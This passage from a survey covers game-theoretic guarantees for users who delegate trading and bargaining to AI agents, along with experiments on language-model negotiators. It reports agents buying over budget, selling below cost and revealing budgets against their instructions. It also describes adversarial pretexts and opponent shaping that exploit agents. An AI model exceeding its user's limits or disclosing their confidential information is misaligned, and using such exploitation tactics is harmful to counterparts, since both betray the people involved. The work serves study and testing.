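To punish the provider that mainly serves planners, the other two tell all their burglars and drivers to name the planner. They guide 90% of the clients in each of those roles, so at least 81% of planners are convicted, and a planner loses about $1,500 on average. The punished provider's total is then at most about −$1,000 per round of play, with its number of clients scaled to one. Shaki and colleagues use a conviction rate of 64%, which gives a looser limit of −$587 that is still enough for their argument. The losses also fall on planners who are clients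 of the punishing providers, although no client in the example has done anything except follow advice.

The theorem therefore guarantees a minimum for each provider's total, but not for any individual client's payoff. Shaki and colleagues leave guarantees for individual users to future work. They present the model as a possible future, not as a description of how providers behave today.

### Changing both agents' instructions

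Two users who report false payoffs separately can both end up worse off, as the two firms did, but if they agree on the false payoffs together, they can sometimes guarantee that neither ends up worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change to the agents' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if every user does at least as well as under the original instructions, whatever the outcome of those would have been. The users don't need to predict how their agents will play or agree on how likely each outcome is.

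In the main example, two countries each leave it to a representative to decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert and whether to send an army. The payoffs are:

| | Claim, armed | Don't claim, armed | Claim, unarmed | Don't claim, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Don't claim, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Claim, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
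| **Don't claim, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country always does better by arming, so by default both representatives arm. Whether they then claim the desert is hard to predict, and if both do, there is a war. The countries can instead jointly instruct their representatives to choose only between the unarmed options and to treat two unarmed claims as worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face the same choice as before, with the options renamed. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed claims, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have had.

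If each representative would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the promise doesn't depend on that figure. It depends on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play.
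- If two games have no such actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, the representatives play them in the same way.

Ordinary learning agents don't fully satisfy either assumption. Exponential weights starts by giving every action the same chance, including bad ones, and random draws can make two runs go differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the names of actions can also matter when they draw players towards a particular outcome.

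Each side's instructions must also depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest contracts or programs that can read one another and carry out the new instructions only if the other side has given matching ones. They prove that such an arrangement can be an equilibrium if default play gives each user at least their minmax payoff. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs instead renegotiate. They work out the default result and, if it is inefficient, replace it with one at least as good for both.

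### How often the method applies

The desert example works because the unarmed options contain a better copy of the armed game. Few games have this structure. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) searches for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. It also tests "token games", in which the agents choose between meaningless symbols and the users commit in advance to the outcome of each combination.

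| What the users can commit to | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| New instructions, as in the desert example | 6.4% |
| A single agreed result | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game in which users can also destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments between users | 46.3% |

Payments make the largest difference because a user who gains a lot from a change can compensate one who would lose. But in 33% of the games, only one of the two users could gain even with payments, and the other would be no worse off. When both can gain, they may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Random payoffs are also a crude substitute for real negotiations, which may offer more or fewer opportunities for such improvements.

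Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose another method for users who can trade with an outsider. The users always choose the result with the highest total payoff and promise the outsider the difference between that total and the total the token game's result would have given the users. They sell this promise in advance and split what the outsider pays. Some improvement of this kind exists in almost any game where the total payoff can vary, provided the outsider thinks a bad result is possible and the sale doesn't affect how the agents play.

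### Better than the default, or above a floor

A safe Pareto improvement compares the user's payoff with what the agents would have done anyway, which may have been terrible. One of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding is always worse for that driver than swerving, so the agents never choose it. The users replace the remaining game with a token game and use payments to produce the new results:

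| Agents' choices | Default payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every result is at least as good as before for both users. But the new game can still leave the first user with −2, whereas having the agent always swerve in the original game would have guaranteed that user 1. The −2 result has to stay bad because otherwise the agents might dare more often, and the comparison with default play would fail.

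An absolute floor also doesn't require anyone else's consent, whereas most safe Pareto improvements require both users to make binding commitments. A hostile opponent would have no reason to make one, and zero-sum games have no safe Pareto improvements.

The two promises can work together when the other user does sign. If the first user's agent always swerves in the token game, the first user gets at least 3 instead of 1. That higher floor holds only if the second user concedes when the agreement requires it, whereas the floor of 1 in the original game depends only on the first user's agent.

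## How well do language-model agents protect their users?

The guarantees so far apply to algorithms that turn payoffs into probabilities by a fixed rule. Most agents that shop and haggle for people are language models, which read a description of the situation and reply in text. Nobody has proved a floor or a regret bound for them, so the evidence on how well they protect users comes mainly from experiments. The results date quickly, and nearly all the models below were about a year old or older by December 2026.

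### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, copies of the company's model Claude traded personal belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system, and nobody could intervene. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

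Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, chance decided whether a person got Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than a tenth of it. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. (The price gaps may be slightly too large, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better ones.)

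The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also showed people their results from all four markets without saying which model had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with only 28 people, a real preference of that strength would reach statistical significance about one time in six.

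But users might not notice a weak agent. A seller who would have accepted $30 for the bicycle and gets $38 has nothing to complain about, and in an ordinary market would never learn that another agent could have got $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't measurably help. Buyers who did so paid $0.56 more on average, a difference well within chance, and aggressive sellers got higher prices almost entirely because they had asked for more. The short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew about their users, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The market was a friendly one among colleagues, and nobody was trying to cheat the agents.

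### Spending limits

Shops and their customers have more sharply opposed interests. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The newest models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) dated from spring 2025, and the oldest was GPT-3.5.

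The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying. Zhu and colleagues also put three weak models against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest. As buyers, the weak models paid 1% to 2% more than R1 paid when it faced itself. As sellers, they took in 7% to 14% less. The paper calls the sellers' figures earnings, but they measure revenue, so the proportional loss of profit was larger. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect house sales.

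Some agents also broke the limits in their instructions:

| Model | Rate of buying over budget | Rate of selling below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buyer exceeded its budget when that budget was at or above the retail price, but many revealed their budgets as soon as the seller asked, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Sellers then quoted prices close to the budget, sometimes above retail, and buyers accepted. The DeepSeek models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 never paid more than retail. Across all models, however, the average discount was almost 9 points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with little money can only accept a low price.

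A limit written into a model's instructions therefore doesn't guarantee the user a minimum outcome. A limit in the payment software, like the one in OpenAI's Wallet, comes much closer, because the software can refuse a $120 charge against a $100 limit even if the model has agreed to it. The user can also keep the true limit from the model, so the model can't reveal it. But the agent can still overpay within the limit.

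### Giving too much away

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people in a game where success can be measured exactly. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, presented the work at a conference in March 2026 but tested May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Qian and colleagues ran a trading game in which three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine offers in all. The 216 human players kept their gains as real money. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent lists every set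 of values the others might have, rules out those that conflict with the trades they have accepted or refused, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% and Gemini 42% to 45%. More elaborate prompts made little difference to either language model.

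People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five for one, and proposed more trades that would have left them worse off than people did. Other language models usually accepted these offers. Any player can avoid a loss by never proposing or accepting a losing trade, and the Bayesian agents follow that rule by design. The language models didn't follow it reliably, although it takes only a little arithmetic.

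Every group consisted of one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much a tougher opponent would take from a generous model. When one model in a group conceded something, another gained it, so the group's total didn't show the loss.

### Deliberate attempts at exploitation

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues), published by Microsoft in May 2026, tests agents against an opponent that looks for weaknesses. The test uses a small market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both. They have five turns to agree.

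When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds, every outcome left both better off or no worse off. Huang and colleagues then generated about 30,000 unusual negotiating strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles and gave them to a GPT-5 buyer. Most relied on far-fetched pretexts that a person would dismiss at once. The table shows how often the seller accepted less than $4 a bean:

| Seller | Negotiations that ended in a loss |
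|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The sellers handled familiar pressure tactics well, but strange ones worked on them. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training concentrates on tricks that fool people.

These rates are averages over strategies that nobody had selected for success. A hostile buyer could use only the few that worked, so the rate against such a buyer might be much higher. The measure also leaves out negotiations in which the pretext only pushed the price from $6 to $4.50. However, the losses it does count are easy to prevent. The seller's security level is what the beans are worth unsold, and one line of ordinary code that rejects any price below $4 would protect it against all 30,000 strategies.

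### Steering an agent that keeps learning

The models in these negotiations didn't change between deals. An agent that keeps training on its own results gives opponents another way to exploit it, similar to how optimizers exploit mean-based algorithms. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024.

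One copy is an ordinary learner that plays a 20-round episode of a simple game, adjusts its parameters to raise its own payoff, and plays again. The other copy, the shaper, adjusts its parameters only after five episodes and receives a running count of all the outcomes. Its training therefore rewards it for moves that change how the learner plays later. The shaper has no access to the learner's parameters or training method.

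The next table gives average payoffs per round after training. The last column is the learner's security level, worked out from the rules of each game.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | What the learner could secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

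In Chicken, the shaper forces the learner down to its security level, the average payoff it could guarantee itself whatever its opponent did. In the other two games, the learner ends far below that level. In matching pennies, it loses almost every round, though it could break even on average by tossing a coin. An opponent can't keep a no-regret agent's average payoff below its security level for long. The learner here was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't provide that guarantee.

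Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a learner and a shaper averaged 3.96 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues altered the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The shaper then led the learner to cooperate, and the learner got 2.86 instead of 1. Whether a user benefits from having their agent shaped depends on the shaper's objective.

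These results all come from one model with two billion parameters, which could only choose between two actions. Larger models that talk to each other may be harder or easier to steer. A user can avoid this particular risk if the agent's parameters stay fixed while it trades, though the agent will still adapt to its opponents if it keeps notes on past deals.

### Measured regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of language models directly. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In each round, the model saw the loss from every action in all earlier rounds and stated the probability with which it would choose each action. The prompt didn't mention regret or suggest a method.

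In most cases, the models' total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms. The models' explanations mentioned adding up past results and randomizing, which those algorithms also do. But regret per round can still fall very slowly. Over 500 rounds of random costs, given only the totals for each action, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly like T^0.85, compared with T^0.6 for one standard algorithm. At those rates, halving the regret per round would take GPT-4o about 100 times as many rounds and the algorithm about six times as many.

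GPT-4 also coped with the classic sequence that defeats Follow the Leader, in which the better of two actions alternates. It noticed the alternation and predicted the next round. Park and colleagues then found two sequences on which they could not reject the hypothesis that its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds:

- In the first, the better action still alternated, but random noise made the pattern harder to see.
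- In the second, an adversary waited for the model to state its probabilities, then charged 10 for the likelier action and nothing for the other.

The second case shows how much regret a model can incur by favouring one action each round. If it gives its favourite a probability of 80%, its average loss is 8 a round. The two actions' losses add up to 10 a round, so the better action loses at most 5 on average, and the model's regret is at least 3 a round. A no-regret algorithm avoids this by keeping the two probabilities close to equal.

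As a remedy, Park and colleagues proposed training models on regret itself, a method that needs no examples of correct actions. It runs the model on a batch of random cost sequences and computes the regret Rⱼ on each. In a simple version, the quantity to minimize is

Σⱼ Rⱼ · Rⱼᵏ / Σⱼ Rⱼᵏ,

a weighted average in which bad sequences count for more. With regrets of 1 and 3, the plain average is 2. The weighted average is 2.5 for k = 1 and 2.98 for k = 4. As k and the batch grow, the training concentrates on the worst case, which is what a guarantee requires.

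For a very simple one-layer model, the best solution is provably equivalent to a known no-regret algorithm. Small models trained this way also did about as well as the standard algorithms in both cases where GPT-4 failed, though GPT-4 still had lower regret in random repeated games. The trained models were far too small to negotiate, so we don't yet know whether the method would work in a real buying agent.

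### A proof about reasoning agents

A proof from March 2026 reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows that agents which reason in a certain way eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, without special training. In each round, such an agent:

1. updates its beliefs about which strategy the opponent is using,
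2. draws one strategy at random according to those beliefs, and
3. plays a best response to the strategy it drew.

An agent that is nearly sure of its opponent's strategy loses little by responding to a single guess. If it gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, two independent draws from those beliefs would differ 18% of the time. Kang proves that the agent's expected loss, calculated from the same beliefs, is at most 18% of the payoff range.

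If play does settle near an equilibrium, each user gets at least about their security level from then on, since no equilibrium pays less. But the theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The game never ends, and everybody sees everybody's actions.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, and the opponent's true strategy is on it.
- The evidence eventually rules out every listed strategy that would call for a different response.
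- All the players reason in this way.
- The game is outside a class that includes rock-paper-scissors.

The coffee game meets the last condition, but the second and fourth are implausible in a market. A seller that designs its pricing to exploit the café's agent is unlikely to be on that agent's list, and it has no reason to follow the same procedure. The theorem also doesn't specify how many rounds the agents need to reach equilibrium, so it doesn't limit their losses before then. The equilibrium may also be a poor one, because an agent that predicts only the opponent's next move settles into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

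In Kang's simulations, the language model Qwen 3.5-27B picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a separate calculation finds the best response. Copies of the agent played each other in five games, and Kang reports that the results agree with the theory. The simulations don't test the agent against opponents the theory doesn't cover.

### Which arrangements sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's price. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and, for comparison, GPT-4o from May 2024. Each had instructions to maximize its own points.

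When they played a game just once, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Defecting is the choice with no regret in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but this result doesn't show whether the models would keep their regret low against an opponent that changes.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. In all four games, 0 is also each player's security level. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

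| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation with full history | New partners each round, with records of their past play and their partners' past play | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Simple reputation | New partners each round, with records of their own past play only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
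| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, but the models cooperated much less when their partners kept changing. The fuller history reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models handled the extra information badly.

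GPT-4o averaged −0.13 with no arrangement, below its user's security level. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games while its opponents defected.

Contracts and mediation can protect a user's guaranteed minimum payoff as well as encourage cooperation. The study's Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2. A player who cooperates then gets 2 whatever the other does, so the guaranteed minimum, or security level, rises from 1 to 2. A mediator can also protect the user, without payments. If it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone, a player who delegates never gets less than 1. Both arrangements need somebody to enforce them, and the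 contract also needs the other player's signature.

In the experiment, the models wrote and chose the contracts themselves, and some served their users badly. A contract can raise the total payoff and still move money from one user to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

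### Auditing an agent from its logs

A user doesn't have to rely on somebody else's experiment if their own agent keeps good records. Suppose the café's agent has bought coffee for 90 days and logged the seller's price every day, including days when it used the catalogue:

| Agent's action | Days at $60 | Days at $90 | Earned | Other action would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered from the seller | 24 | 12 | $1,080 | $720 |
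| Used the catalogue | 36 | 18 | $1,080 | $1,620 |

As in the earlier 90-day example, the user averages $24 a day and the external regret is $6 a day. Ordering was the right choice on the days the agent ordered, and the whole shortfall comes from the catalogue days. Making the same comparison row by row gives the swap regret, which is also $6 a day here.

If the seller shows its price only to customers who order, the auditor lacks the last figure. The auditor can estimate it from the days when the agent did order, as a bandit algorithm does, but only with a record of how likely the agent was to order each day. A language model that outputs only its choice leaves no such record, so the auditor would have to run it many times on the same history, or have it state its probabilities, as Park and colleagues did.

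Park and colleagues offer two tests of whether an agent's regret per round is shrinking. The first checks whether it falls from one round to the next more often than a coin toss would explain. The second fits a straight line to the logarithm of total regret against the logarithm of the number of rounds. A slope below 1 suggests that regret per round is shrinking.

An agent can easily pass the first test even if its average regret never vanishes. Suppose the seller charges $60 every day and the agent uses the catalogue every tenth day for no good reason. Each lapse costs $20, so the regret stays at about $2 a day indefinitely. But the average falls slightly on each of the nine days after a lapse and jumps on the tenth. Over 100 days it falls 81 times out of 99, and under the test the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in a billion. The second test does better here, because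 total regret grows in proportion to time and the slope is close to 1. But if the slope is slightly below 1 over a few hundred rounds, we can't tell whether regret is vanishing or levelling off at a few dollars a day.

A clean audit shows only how the agent did against opponents it has already met. GPT-4 would have passed an audit on most of Park and colleagues' sequences, and it failed on two that they designed after studying it. Rare losses are also easy to miss. If an agent loses money in 0.5% of deals, as GPT-5 did in Microsoft's tests, an auditor needs a log of about 600 deals for a 95% chance of seeing even one such loss, assuming every counterpart uses the same tactics.

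The audit also assumes that the other side would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. It would therefore count cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner as a mistake, and it can't show that the café's own behaviour pushed the price up. Because the audit relies on the agent's record of what the user wants, it would count the second snowboard as a successful purchase.

Negotiations in ordinary language are harder still to evaluate, because there is no list of actions to compare and no record of what a seller would have said to a different opening offer. Anthropic addressed this by running several markets in parallel with different models, and a large company could do something similar by assigning its purchases to two agents at random. It would learn which agent gets better prices, but not how far either falls short of the best possible deal. A person buying one house has no other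 purchases to compare, and any user has to start a new record of the agent's performance when the provider replaces the model.
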